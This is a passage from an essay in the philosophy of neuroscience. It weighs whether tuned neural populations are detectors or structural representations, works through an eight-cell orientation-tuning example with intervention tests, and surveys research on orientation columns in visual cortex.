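Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer Morgan with the example of a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature, and the strip's shape at 33° is closer to its shape at 34° than to its shape at 17°. They imagine altering the strip so that its 33° shape is closer to its 17° shape than to its 34° shape. As long as each temperature still has its own shape and each shape still switches the furnace correctly, the thermostat works, whereas a map with its dots shuffled would be useless. They conclude that structural similarity is "epiphenomenal" in detectors, meaning that it plays no part in making them work.

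Making sure that each shape still switches the furnace correctly would take a good deal of engineering. Suppose the thermostat has a single contact, and the strip straightens as the room cools, closing the contact below 20°. If the 33° shape now lies next to the 17° shape, the strip will close the contact in a hot room and the furnace will make it hotter. The device would have to be rebuilt, perhaps with a separate contact for each shape. Regulating temperature therefore doesn't require the shapes to be in order, but this particular thermostat does.

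Even so, the ordinary thermostat never compares one shape with another. In Shea's terms, it is merely organised, like the bee dance, while the rebuilt thermostat is nominal, like the alarm calls. A similar change can make a shuffled map usable. A traveller who also had a table of the true distances between every two towns would still find her way, but she would get the distances from the table instead of the map.

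Nirshberg and Shapiro think that a rebuilt thermostat shows the reverse. If a complex of indicators regulates the furnace correctly, they say, its states must stand in the same relations as the temperatures do, although we may need the proper "key" to see this. They give an example based on the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's account of mental images. In a sheet of cells with four rows and four columns, where each cell is either on or off, a two-by-two block of "on" cells represents a square. Nirshberg and Shapiro hold that the pattern would still represent a square if the cells were scattered or arranged in a single row, provided that later processes interpreted it in the right way. If later processing treated "above" as "diagonal to", the original block might represent a diamond.

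They are right that the layout in the tissue doesn't settle the question, but the key has to exist physically somewhere in the brain. The key is the cells' connections, because when a cell moves from the sheet to the row, its connections must move with it if the pattern is to keep its effects. Connections could serve as the key in two quite different ways.

Suppose a later cell fires only when it gets input from all four active cells, and its firing stands for "square". It would work equally well wherever those four cells sat, because its response depends only on which cells are active, not on whether one counts as being to the left of another. Shea's conditions rule out calling the four cells "adjacent" because of how the later cell responds to them, since adjacency would then consist in the readout's own reaction.

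Suppose instead that each cell is also connected to the cell for the next position on the right, and that the brain can pass activity along these connections to shift the whole pattern by one step. An animal could use such shifts to find out whether a shape in one place matches a shape in another. The connections are between the cells themselves and don't depend on what a later stage does with the result. If we rearranged the cells in a row and kept their connections, the shifting would still work, so the row would be a map even though it isn't laid out like one. Nirshberg and Shapiro's array fits both descriptions, so we can't tell from that example alone whether the relations are used.

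Gładziejewski and Miłkowski link a map's match with the world to successful action, but Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the same holds for the frog's bug detector. If we kept the fibre's activity fixed but broke its link with flies, the frog would snap as before and catch nothing. They are right, but this intervention changes the link between one vehicle and one thing. To test whether relations among vehicles matter, an experimenter has to preserve every such link and change only the relations, as the cricket's injection would.

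### Who or what is steering

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also propose a criterion based on control. They compare two people crossing a city. One knows the route so well that she just reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation. We can explain the first person's turns by what she encounters in the city, but to explain the second person's turns we have to mention what is stored in the device.

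On this account, the environment controls how detectors respond, even when they have no direct contact with what they are for. Some bacteria contain magnetic particles that respond to magnetic north, which leads the bacteria towards oxygen-free water because the two lie in the same direction. The bacteria are still only reacting to their surroundings. When a system uses a structural representation, its internal structure helps determine what happens next, which is why someone can plan next month's trip on a digital map.

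Control from within doesn't require such off-line use. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine a system with no sensors, which copes because its internal states unfold in step with its surroundings. The toy car steered by a slot in a card comes close to this. Ramsey uses a version of it as one of his main examples of structural representation, and Morgan points out that the car's groove can't be run off-line, because it works only when coupled to the car's motion. Requiring off-line use would therefore exclude Ramsey's own example, which an account based on where control lies can include.

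Body clocks are harder to classify. Artiga notes that a circadian rhythm might be a detector of time that can work for some days without direct input from outside. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski offer a partial answer: internal control isn't sufficient, and the system must also exploit a similarity. It is arguable whether a clock does this. An organism may respond to only one state of its clock at a time, but the clock keeps time only because its states follow one another at the right intervals.

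The criterion also won't classify every mechanism as either a detector or a map, because most real systems combine the two. A navigation device, for example, has a map and a receiver that detects its location. In predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, an internal model predicts what the senses will register, and sensory input corrects the model when it is wrong. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat the model as a structural representation and the sensory apparatus as a sort of detector. Morgan mentions a view on which the "edge detectors" of visual cortex signal the size of the mismatch between prediction and input. On that view, the cells would be detectors used to correct a map, and asking whether the system contains detectors or a map would be a mistake.

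### One kind or several

According to Artiga, the two camps are probably talking at cross-purposes, because they mean different things by "using" a structure. He sets out a series of definitions, each stricter than the last:

| What the definition requires | An example that meets it |
|---|---|
| A correspondence explains why the system succeeds in using the states | The cricket's two-state cell |
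| Success also depends on relations between states matching relations in the world | A bee's learnt link between yellow and nectar |
| Some component also responds to the relation between states | Synchrony as a sign of "same object" |
| The system also performs different mathematical operations on the states | An insect that returns to food by comparing its view with a stored one |
| The system can also work off-line | Place cells, if rats plan routes with them |

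The second definition is easy to meet, as the bee example shows. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, and the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar. Once the paint has gone, they will do worse than bees that learnt about yellow beside a field of sunflowers. The bees' success depends on whether the link between two of their internal states matches a lasting causal link in the world. But the mechanism may be just two connected detectors, probably with no part that responds to the strength of the link.

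Artiga uses this series to pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks structural representations are a distinctive and central kind because they use a structure. Under the lenient definitions, simple detectors or pairs of them qualify. Under the strict ones, we may be impressed by the added features rather than the structure, since we would take any mechanism that deals with absent things as a clear case of representation, whatever we thought about structure. He also doubts that the added features occur together in nature often enough to form one scientific kind. The clock that runs without input is one of his examples of the features occurring separately.

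Artiga presents these points as challenges, not a refutation. They are most serious for those who want structural representation to play the role in a theory of mind that Ramsey asks of it. They matter little for judging a particular population, because each row of the table gives a yes-or-no question about that population. But we can't settle whether the population is a "structural representation" until we pick a row. An exploited relation in Shea's sense belongs in the third row.

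Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, thinks that structural representation is a single kind, and that it is the same thing as analog representation. In an analog representation, a physical magnitude rises and falls with the magnitude it represents, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer does with temperature. The representing magnitude is a monotonic function of the represented one, so it never falls when the other rises, though it may stay the same for changes smaller than the instrument's resolution. A digital thermometer works differently, since going from 14 to 15 only replaces one pattern of digits with another. Photographs and maps are analog along several dimensions at once.

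Maley's definition excludes made-up orderings. Suppose a thermometer's liquid stood at 12 cm for 0°, at 44 cm for 1° and at 5 cm for 2°. We could define an order on these heights that matched the order of the temperatures, but the heights would not rise with the temperature. The definition therefore excludes the scrambled thermostat strip, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would want, and puts ordinary thermometers in the same class as maps, as Morgan would.

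Maley deliberately doesn't explain what makes something a representation. The temperature of the Nikola Tesla statue in his office probably follows that of the room, but he doesn't think the statue represents the room's temperature. He also separates a representation from the operations that a system performs on it. We can therefore use his definition to identify candidate representations, but not to determine whether later processing uses their relations.

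Tuned neurons also fit the definition less neatly than Maley suggests when he gives orientation-tuned cells as an example. Such a cell's firing rate rises and then falls as orientation changes, so the rate is not a monotonic function of orientation. At a fixed contrast, the rate is a monotonic function of how far the edge is from the cell's preferred orientation. Orientation is also circular, so any "less than" ordering of all orientations must have a break somewhere.

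The definition suits the population better than the single cell. The distance between two activity patterns is a magnitude, and so is the angle between two edges. In a large population with evenly spaced, identical bell-shaped tuning curves, the distance never falls as the angle grows, though it may level off. Maley makes a similar mistake about place cells when he writes that nearby cells represent nearby places, since the recordings Artiga cites found small clusters at most. The degree to which cells are active together is also a magnitude, and a better candidate than the physical distance between them.

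### What each position implies for tuned neurons

Two animals could have orientation-tuned cells with identical tuning curves but use them differently. In one animal, each cell has its own connections to a movement suited to its preferred tilt, and the relations between cells play no role. In the other, activity can pass from each cell to the cell with the next preferred orientation. When this animal lines up its paw with an edge, activity starts at the cell for the paw's current tilt, and the number of steps to the cell for the edge's tilt determines how far the paw turns.

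Morgan's argument applies equally to both animals. If the cells guide behaviour because they track tilt, they are both detectors and structural representations. The animals still differ, but Morgan would have to describe the difference in other terms. On Maley's definition, the activity patterns also have the same analog structure in both animals, because the distances between patterns depend only on the tuning curves.

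Nirshberg and Shapiro would count each cell in either animal as a structural representation. By the reasoning they apply to the alarm calls, the whole set would count as a structural representation only in the second animal, because only that animal benefits from relations between cells. Shea's conditions and the third row of Artiga's table also fit the second animal better, because the number of steps between its cells stands for an angle and its movement depends on that number. A researcher with only the tuning curves couldn't tell the two animals apart.

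Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would also ask what drives the activity. If the second animal's cells respond only while an edge is in view, the edge mostly controls them. If the animal can run the same steps with nothing in front of it, to work out the turn for an edge it saw a moment ago, the activity is partly controlled from within. The same neurons could then work as detectors at one moment and as part of a map at the next.

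## How to test a population code, with an eight-cell example

To find out which of two such animals is on the table, a researcher has to change the relation between the cells while leaving alone what each cell responds to and what it causes. The work goes in this order:

1. Name the vehicles. They may be single cells or whole patterns of activity, and a relation between two cells is a different thing from a relation between two patterns.
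2. Name the relation. Two cells can lie close together on the cortical sheet, have overlapping tuning curves, or have a strong connection between them. Two patterns can lie close together in activity space. These relations often go together in real tissue, but each needs its own test.
3. Find the readout, the later process that turns the population's activity into a decision, a movement or a further code.
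4. Intervene on that relation and, as far as possible, on nothing else, and see whether the animal gets worse at its task.

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, offer four criteria that help with this work. They want to know which neural activity could mirror the similarities between conscious experiences, such as the fact that blue looks more like purple than like orange. Researchers can measure those similarities only through what people report or do, so any neural relation that mirrors them must also shape people's behaviour. The criteria draw heavily on Shea and apply just as well where consciousness is not the topic:

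- Sensitivity: changing the relation changes later processing in some way.
- Organisation: the effect is systematic, so that small changes in the relation make small differences and larger changes make larger ones.
- Exploitation: later processing actually uses the relation, and doesn't merely receive activity in which the relation holds.
- Contextualisation: what the activity stands for depends on the processing before and after it, so the researcher has to look beyond the population itself.

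### Eight cells and an edge at 30°

Let eight cells prefer orientations of 0°, 22.5°, 45° and so on up to 157.5°. For an edge at orientation $\theta$, the cell that prefers $\phi$ fires at

$$r = 10\,\bigl(1+\cos 2(\theta-\phi)\bigr)$$

spikes per second. The 2 makes the curve repeat every 180°, as orientation does. Each cell reaches 20 spikes per second at its preferred orientation and falls silent for an edge at right angles to it. The numbers are invented and leave out noise. An edge at 30° produces these rates:

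| Preferred orientation | Rate for an edge at 30° |
|---|---|
| 0° | 15.0 |
| 22.5° | 19.7 |
| 45° | 18.7 |
| 67.5° | 12.6 |
| 90° | 5.0 |
| 112.5° | 0.3 |
| 135° | 1.3 |
| 157.5° | 7.4 |

A winner-take-all readout keeps only the preferred value of the most active cell. Here it gives 22.5°, an error of 7.5°. It gives the same answer for every edge between 11.25° and 33.75°, so an animal that relied on it couldn't tell an edge at 15° from one at 30°.

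A population vector uses all eight cells. Each cell contributes an arrow that points in its preferred direction and is as long as its firing rate, and the readout adds the arrows together. Orientation needs one adjustment. Edges at 10° and 170° differ by only 20°, but arrows at 10° and 170° would average to 90°, which is as wrong as an answer can be. If we double the angles first, the arrows point to 20° and 340° and average to 0°, which is correct. For the edge at 30°, the sum is

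$$\Bigl(\sum_i r_i\cos 2\phi_i,\ \sum_i r_i\sin 2\phi_i\Bigr) = (20,\ 34.6)$$

This arrow points to 60°, and half of that is 30°. With these tuning curves, the answer is exact for every edge. A nervous system could do this calculation, because each of the two sums needs only a fixed set of connections from the eight cells to a later stage.

Paßler and Doerig use winner-take-all to explain how a brain could have an orderly population of neurons without using the order. In their example, a colour map responds to similar colours with overlapping patterns, but the next stage keeps only the strongest signal. Each colour then has its own single active neuron, and the signal for orange differs as much from the signal for red as from the signal for blue. They point out that Zaidi and Conway proposed such a readout for colour in 2019, so the possibility is a serious one.

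Some order can survive this, though. Suppose each winning orientation cell makes the animal turn its paw to that cell's preferred tilt. Neighbouring winners then produce similar movements because somebody, or evolution, set up each of the eight outputs separately to do so. Eight separate reflexes can therefore produce orderly behaviour, so the researcher has to test the readout itself.

The same eight rates also illustrate contextualisation. Imagine eight other cells that prefer directions of motion at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on to 315°, with curves of the same shape that repeat every 360°. Motion towards 60° would produce exactly the rates in the table, so the rates alone don't determine whether they represent a tilt of 30° or motion towards 60°. Paßler and Doerig make the same point with two activity spaces of the same shape, one with red–green and blue–yellow axes and the other with axes for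 pleasantness and emotional arousal. Only the connections to the rest of the brain determine which of the two a space represents.

### Moving cells and narrowing curves

Distance on the cortical sheet is the easiest relation to test with a thought experiment. If we rearranged the eight cells but kept all their incoming and outgoing connections, each cell would receive the same input, fire at the same rate and affect the same later cells. The population vector would still give 30° and winner-take-all would still give 22.5°. Distance on the sheet therefore fails the sensitivity criterion, and Paßler and Doerig draw the same conclusion about the layout of the visual cortex. If the longer connections delayed some spikes enough to matter, the relation to test would be the delay.

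Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, looks for the same result in living animals. Hartmann and colleagues (2016) fitted rats with caps of infrared sensors wired to the part of the cortex that normally receives touch signals. In some rats the wiring matched the layout of the body, so that the sensor facing forwards fed the region for the head, and in others it didn't. All the rats eventually learnt to discriminate infrared lights well, although those with the orderly wiring learnt faster. Facchin concludes that the layout doesn't guide behaviour. The results fit this conclusion, but he admits that the experiment also changed which sensor fed which neurons. This is a serious limitation, because in the thought experiment the wires stay attached. The faster learning might come from existing connections between cells, which usually go along with closeness on the sheet, rather than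 from the layout itself.

Replacing each rate $r$ by $r^2/20$ narrows the tuning curves, so they overlap less, but every cell keeps its preferred orientation and its top rate of 20. A cell now drops to half its top rate about 33° from its preferred orientation instead of 45°. For the edge at 30°, winner-take-all still gives 22.5° and the population vector still gives exactly 30°. Neither readout depends on how much the curves overlap, at least without noise.

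The narrowing does change some distances in activity space. The distance between the patterns for two edges 45° apart rises from 28.3 to 30 spikes per second, while the distance for edges at right angles stays at 40. Shea suspects that people judge similarity by a process that compares two patterns. Such a process would now rate edges 45° apart as slightly less alike. Winner-take-all and the population vector don't make this comparison, because each uses one pattern at a time.

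### Exchanging the outgoing wires

A more drastic intervention leaves the inputs alone and swaps the outgoing connections of the cells that prefer 22.5° and 112.5°. For an edge at 30°, the 22.5° cell still fires at 19.7 spikes per second, but its spikes now have the effects that spikes from the 112.5° cell had before. Winner-take-all gives 112.5°. The population vector becomes (−7.3, 7.3), which points to 135°, and halving that angle gives an orientation of 67.5°.

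Both readouts fail, but this doesn't show that the animal relied on the order of its cells. If the wires of a doorbell and a smoke alarm were swapped, people would respond wrongly to both, even though the two devices don't form a map. Similarly, the exchange changed what two individual cells stand for in later processing. That would disrupt a collection of unrelated detectors as much as a map, so the test can't distinguish between them.

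Testing many orientations can help identify the readout. Winner-take-all goes wrong only when one of the two exchanged cells wins, which happens for a quarter of all orientations. The population vector goes wrong at almost every orientation, because it now gives only two values, 67.5° for every edge between 22.5° and 112.5° and 157.5° for every edge outside that range. The two exchanged cells supply half of the vector's component along one axis, and reversing their half exactly cancels the half from the other cells.

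### Activating two cells at once

Experimenters can also stimulate cells directly, as they do with electrodes in real columns. Suppose they make the cells for 0° and 45° fire at 20 spikes per second each and keep the other six silent. No single edge would produce this pattern. Winner-take-all gives 0° or 45°, depending on which small disturbance breaks the tie. The population vector gives 22.5°, although the cell that prefers 22.5° is silent. If the 45° cell fires at only 10 spikes per second, the population vector moves to 13.3°, while winner-take-all gives 0°.

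The test separates the two readout rules in the example, but it may not in real tissue. If neighbouring cells excite one another, activity at 0° and 45° could spread to the cell between them and make it the most active, and winner-take-all would then give 22.5° too. The researcher would also need to record from the middle cell.

Suppose the test shows that the animal averages. Does averaging use a relation between the cells, or does it only add up separate labels?

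There is a reasonable case for the first view, because the answer depends on which cells are active together. The cell for 0° contributes to an answer of 22.5° when the other active cell prefers 45°, and to an answer of 33.75° when the other prefers 67.5°. If the other cell prefers 90°, the two arrows cancel and there is no answer. Averaging also works only because the angle between any two arrows is twice the angle between the edges their cells prefer. Even with correct labels, the estimate can be wrong. If the experimenter silences the cell for 22.5° and shows the edge at 30°, the other seven arrows still point the right way, but the estimate moves to 36.8° because the arrows are no longer evenly spaced.

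On the second view, the readout just adds eight terms, each of which depends only on one cell's rate and outgoing connections. A shop's till adds prices in the same way, and the bill is wrong if an item is missed, but we wouldn't say that the till uses a relation between the prices. The angle between two arrows is also a fact about how the readout responds to two cells, and Shea excludes relations that consist in the readout's own reactions. The sum stands for the tilt of one edge, just as the difference between two eye-angle signals stands for the distance of one object.

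On Shea's conditions the second view is right, and a population read by averaging is organised but not structural. The first view relies on a weaker notion of use, which requires only that the output vary smoothly with the arrangement of the active cells. Paßler and Doerig's exploitation criterion can support either view. Averaging carries the similarity of patterns through to behaviour, as they require. But they also follow Shea on bee dances, and computing a population vector, like a bee's watching a dance, involves no comparison between two signals.

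### Passing activity to the next cell

The case changes if the cells also act on one another. For example, each cell could connect to the cell with the next preferred orientation, with the cell for 157.5° connecting back to the cell for 0°. When a signal opens these connections, each cell takes on the firing rate of the cell before it.

Suppose the animal sees the edge at 30°, the light goes out, and the animal rolls its head so that the edge now lies at 52.5° relative to its eyes. If the head movement opens the connections once, the pattern for 30° becomes exactly the pattern for 52.5°, and the animal can still reach for the edge correctly. When a fly turns, a bump of activity moves around its head-direction ring in a broadly similar way.

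Now exchange the cells for 22.5° and 112.5° again, but this time exchange their inputs and their outgoing labels together, and leave the connections from cell to cell where they were. Each cell that responds to an orientation still has the effects that suit that orientation. With the edge in view, the population vector gives 30° and winner-take-all gives 22.5°, just as before. The exchange shows up only when the animal has to update:

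| Preferred orientation | Before the step | After one step, order intact | After one step, two cells exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 22.5° | 19.7 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 45° | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| 67.5° | 12.6 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| 90° | 5.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 112.5° | 0.3 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 135° | 1.3 | 0.3 | 19.7 |
| 157.5° | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Population vector | 30° | 52.5° | 105° |
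| Winner-take-all | 22.5° | 45° | 135° |

The cell for 0° now passes its activity to the cell for 112.5°, and the cell for 22.5° passes its to the cell for 135°. One step should have added 22.5° but added 75°.

The argument about detectors required this intervention, which preserves every link between a cell and its orientation and changes only whether "next cell" matches "22.5° further round". A set of separate detectors would work as well as before, but an animal that updates by passing activity from cell to cell loses its ability to do so. The next-cell relation holds whatever later stages do with the cells, the step works the same way at every cell, and its match with rotation explains why the animal reaches correctly. So the relation meets Shea's conditions, provided that learning or selection has stabilised reaching for unseen edges.

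The result also depends on the kind of permutation. Moving every input and label one place round the ring preserves the order, so the step still gives 52.5°, whereas reversing the order sends the step the wrong way and gives 7.5°. These graded results are better evidence than a plain failure, which might only mean that the surgery had harmed the cells. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's recovery test also applies here. If the researcher exchanges the two cells and then reconnects the steps to follow the new order, updating should work again.

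The exchange would do no harm if the animal updated in some other way, for example if a later stage added 22.5° to the finished estimate of 30°. The eight cells would then supply only a starting value, and the researcher should look for any exploited relation in the later stage.

The brain can also use a relation between cells in one task and not in another. If the animal only has to judge edges it can see, cutting the connections between cells doesn't change its judgments. Paßler and Doerig use such cuts to argue against integrated information theory, which identifies conscious experience with the whole cause-and-effect structure of the brain, including its inactive parts. Removing an inactive connection changes that structure without changing anything the person reports. A test of a population code should therefore use the task in which the relation is supposed to matter.

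### What a decoder or a matching geometry can't establish

These interventions are necessary because recordings alone can't reveal how the brain uses the activity. Researchers often train a decoder, a statistical procedure that estimates the stimulus from the recorded activity, and take its success as a sign that the brain represents the stimulus. In the example, a researcher who records all eight cells can calculate the population vector and recover 30° exactly, even if the animal uses a winner-take-all readout and acts on 22.5°, or if no readout is connected at all.

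Both kinds of doubt arise in studies of the brain. Brouwer and Heeger (2009) found that activity patterns in the visual area V4 matched the circle of perceived colours more closely than patterns in V1 did. But Paßler and Doerig point out that several areas matched to some degree, and that the best match may not be the one the brain uses. Stages before and after the one it uses can show similar correlations.

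A correlation can also be a by-product of something else in the population. When monkeys choose between rewards, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, fire in proportion to the value of the chosen option. Burnston (2020), in *Contents, vehicles, and complex data analysis in neuroscience*, describes a study by Hunt and colleagues (2015) in which the activity of the whole population rose faster on high-value trials. A decoder would have found chosen value in these cells, but once the researchers accounted for this difference in speed, chosen value explained nothing further about the cells' firing.

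Comparing representational geometry is a finer kind of match, but it raises the same problem. A population's representational geometry is the set of distances between its activity patterns for different stimuli. Researchers usually arrange these distances in a representational dissimilarity matrix, with a row and a column for each stimulus, and can compare it with a table of how alike the stimuli are, or how alike people judge them to be. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that tuning determines geometry, but that different tunings can produce the same geometry. The matrix stays the same if we relabel the neurons or rotate the whole set of patterns in activity space.

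In the example, the patterns for two edges that differ by $\Delta$ lie a distance of

$$d = 40\,|\sin \Delta|$$

apart. Now take just two cells, with rates of $20(1+\cos 2\theta)$ and $20(1+\sin 2\theta)$. They prefer 0° and 45° and reach 40 spikes per second. The distance between their patterns is also $40\,|\sin\Delta|$, so the two populations have identical matrices, although one has eight cells and the other has two. The single-cell tuning is different, and so is everything one might say about what each cell detects.

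The interventions show even more clearly that the code's geometry doesn't determine how the network uses it. Exchanging the outgoing wires of two cells ruins both readouts but changes no firing rates, so the geometry stays the same. Exchanging inputs and labels together reassigns the rates to different cells and ruins updating, but leaves every distance in the matrix unchanged.

Geometry is still useful. According to Kriegeskorte and Wei, it determines how well an ideal observer could perform a range of perceptual tasks, so it limits what any readout could achieve. If two stimuli produce the same pattern, no later stage can separate them using that population alone. Geometry can therefore rule out some hypotheses about how the population is used, but we need evidence from downstream to support one.

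### Facchin's doubts about structural vehicles

Facchin thinks nobody has yet observed a structural representation in a brain, as Gładziejewski defines the term. This widely adopted definition includes the same conditions on use and error as Lee and Calder's list, and it applies to a single vehicle whose parts correspond one to one with the parts of its target. Facchin looks for such vehicles at three scales.

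A single neuron's response doesn't seem to have parts that stand for parts of the stimulus. Neuroscientists don't claim, for example, that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of a bar and a later spike for the right end, and it would be odd to do so.

Facchin argues that the layout of cortical maps isn't used and that their cells don't correspond one to one with anything. Cells in MT, a visual area concerned with motion, respond to the direction of motion, but also to the stimulus's position, size, speed and depth. Place cells respond to smells, touch and the timing of events as well as to places. As movements improve after birth, more sites in the motor cortex come to control more than one limb or more than one part of a limb, so the match with the body gets worse.

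At the scale of activity space, Facchin objects that the eight cells can't produce the patterns for 30° and 60° at the same moment. Parts have to exist together to make up a whole, so the loop of patterns describes what the cells can do and is not a thing in the head. Shea would reply that a structural representation can be a collection of vehicles rather than a single vehicle. Facchin answers that such a collection is abstract, and that philosophers who explain the mind by concrete mechanisms can't use abstract parts.

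This last objection is a good reason not to call the loop itself a map. It is weaker against the relation that mattered in the updating example, because the eight cells and the connections between them all exist at once. Facchin grants that his argument about layout does not apply to the tendency of one place cell to activate another, because changing that tendency would change how the cells turn inputs into outputs.

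Facchin's objection about one-to-one correspondence remains. In the example, all eight cells fire for an edge at 30°, so if a cell stood for everything that makes it fire, no cell would stand for just one orientation. But each readout gives a cell a single label. A spike from the cell for 0° pushes the population vector towards 0°, whatever edge produced it. A cell that feeds several readouts may have a different label in each, which is another reason to apply the contextualisation criterion before deciding what it stands for. This reply depends on knowing the readout, and for most real populations nobody knows it in enough detail. Facchin's scepticism is therefore a fair report on the evidence, even if one rejects his definition.

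Whether the eight cells count as a structural representation depends on the definition. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin now distinguishes four conceptions that writers have conflated under that name. One is the single map-like vehicle. Another, which he calls a structural simulation, is a system whose changes of state mirror changes in the world. For example, a shop's computer takes the present stock and the items sold, and moves to a state that corresponds to the remaining stock. The eight cells with their step connections fit this description, because the present pattern and a head movement lead to the pattern for the new tilt. Someone could therefore accept every argument in the earlier paper against single map-like vehicles and still count the updating ring as a structural representation in this second sense.

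### Burnston's doubts about dividing a population

Burnston raises a problem for the first step in the procedure, naming the vehicles. Many neurons have mixed selectivity, so several variables affect their firing at once. For example, one cell might fire at $10+t+c$ spikes per second and another at $10+t-c$, where $t$ depends on an edge's tilt and $c$ on its colour. A readout can recover $t$ from the sum of the two rates and $c$ from their difference, but neither cell can be named as the tilt cell or the colour cell.

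His main example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013). Monkeys watched a field of moving red and green dots and, depending on a cue, had to report either the direction in which most dots moved or the most common colour, using an eye movement. The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and found that most cells responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice. They treated the population's activity at each moment as a point in activity space and looked for the directions in which each variable moved that point. Motion and colour both moved it in both tasks, but only the relevant one moved it steadily towards a choice.

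The researchers also trained an artificial network on the task and gave it brief pulses of motion or colour. In the colour task, a pulse of colour moved the network's activity to a new place along a line of stable states that led towards a choice. After a pulse of motion, the activity drifted back to where it had been. In the motion task, the effects were reversed. This is evidence of how such a population could work, but the researchers did not give these pulses to the monkeys.

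Shea describes the case with two vehicles. One represents which task is on, and the other varies along two dimensions, motion and colour. Burnston objects that nothing in the population favours this division over two separate vehicles for motion and colour, or a single vehicle with three dimensions, because the same cells contribute to all of them throughout the trial. Shea answers that combining everything into one vehicle would hide how the system manages the task. Burnston replies that the division is a convenient way to describe the process but doesn't show that the brain contains those parts.

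Burnston still allows that the population represents something. He proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each content has its own effect on the system's activity, and these effects together enable the system to perform its task. The vehicles can then share all their cells. He also holds that the prefrontal population as a whole has a structural correspondence with the task.

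If he is right, researchers can't always run the tests above one cell at a time. In the two-cell example, raising the first cell's rate by 2 spikes per second raises both $t$ and $c$ by 1, so the animal would misjudge both tilt and colour. To change the tilt alone, the experimenter has to raise both rates by the same amount.

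## Orientation and motion-direction columns in visual cortex

A cat's orientation columns look more like a printed map than any other tuned population does. Preferred orientation varies in a regular pattern across the surface of the cortex, so a researcher who knows the pattern can tell from a cell's position which orientation it prefers. It is much less clear whether any part of the cat's brain uses that position.

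### Columns and pinwheels

Hubel and Wiesel (1962) lowered microelectrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and found the orientation of bar or edge that drove each cell best. They often found the two orientations at which the cell barely responded and took the midpoint, which usually fixed the preferred orientation to within 5° or 10°. Whenever they recorded two or three cells at once, the cells preferred the same orientation. Successive cells along a track usually did too, until the electrode advanced very slightly and all the cells around it preferred a new orientation.

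How often the preferred orientation changed depended on the angle of the track. It stayed the same along four tracks that ran straight or nearly straight down through the cortex, and changed along every oblique track. In one experiment, a slightly oblique track passed through three orientations, while a much more oblique one nearby passed through nine. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that cells with a common preference form columns, each about half a millimetre wide at the surface and containing thousands of cells. At this stage they saw no rule in the sequence of columns. The difference in preferred orientation between neighbouring columns was sometimes barely detectable and sometimes as large as 45° to 90°.

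The orderly arrangement of orientation columns became clear in macaques. As an electrode moved along the cortex, the preferred orientation shifted almost every time it advanced, in steps too small to show whether the columns had distinct edges. The preferred orientation kept rotating in the same direction, so a graph of orientation against distance was almost a straight line for up to several millimetres. A full 180° rotation spanned between half a millimetre and a millimetre. Occasionally the rotation reversed direction or the preferred orientation jumped by as much as 90°.

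Optical imaging later showed the whole pattern at once. Active cortex reflects light slightly differently from resting cortex, so a camera above the exposed surface can record which patches respond to each orientation. In *The layout of iso-orientation domains in area 18 of cat visual cortex*, Bonhoeffer and Grinvald (1993) used this method on an area next to the cat's V1 and found pinwheels. Around the centre of a pinwheel, the preferred orientation turns steadily, so a full circuit passes through every orientation once.

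The same sheet also holds a map of the retina, and the two arrangements interfere with each other. Hubel and Wiesel found that receptive fields within a column were scattered, apparently at random, so the retinal map broke down at that scale. *Distortions of visuotopic map match orientation singularities in primary visual cortex* (1997) reports a more regular effect in cats, in which receptive field position changed quickly across the cortex where preferred orientation did. If some later stage inferred places from distances on the sheet, it would have to correct for this.

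### The layout without a reader

Ohki and colleagues (2005) imaged individual neurons in the visual cortex of rats. The cells were strongly tuned to orientation, but neighbouring cells often preferred quite different orientations, with no visible order. This is called a salt-and-pepper layout. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* lists orientation columns in primates, carnivores, hoofed mammals and tree shrews, but not in rodents.

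Grey squirrels see well but still have a salt-and-pepper layout, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the difference. Tree shrews have orientation columns in a V1 of about 60 mm², while rabbits lack them in a V1 of about 80 mm² (*Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*), so the size of V1 doesn't explain it either. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* (Jung, Almasi and colleagues, 2022) reports pinwheels in a wallaby, which is only distantly related to cats and monkeys.

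Rats and mice have no orientation columns but can learn to tell orientations apart, so an animal doesn't need columns for orientation tuning or for acting on it. However, a cat's brain might still use its columns.

Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed fifty years of research on columns of all kinds and came to the "disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Much of their case came from comparisons between species, but they also reported differences within a single species, which are more telling than the difference between cats and rats. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, cite Horton and Adams's figures for ocular dominance columns, alternating bands of cortex that favour the left or the right eye. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had none. Others had them in only part of V1, although their vision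 was intact.

Haueis and Margulies recommend no longer using "cortical column" to name a basic building block that performs the same computation throughout the cortex. They don't deny that columns exist or that the concept is useful for other purposes, such as testing new imaging methods. *Columnar connectome* presents the opposing view that columns are the cortex's processing units, because the tens of thousands of neurons in a column share a preference and respond together to a single stimulus. This argument concerns what happens inside a column, so even if it is right, the order of the columns, which makes the cortex look like a map, could still have no function.

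Two kinds of explanation account for the order without assuming that any process reads it. One attributes the order to the incoming fibres. *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex* presents a model in which the arrangement of fibres from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, determines both the cells' tuning and the map. It cites experiments in which researchers redirected ferrets' visual input to the auditory cortex, and orientation modules formed there.

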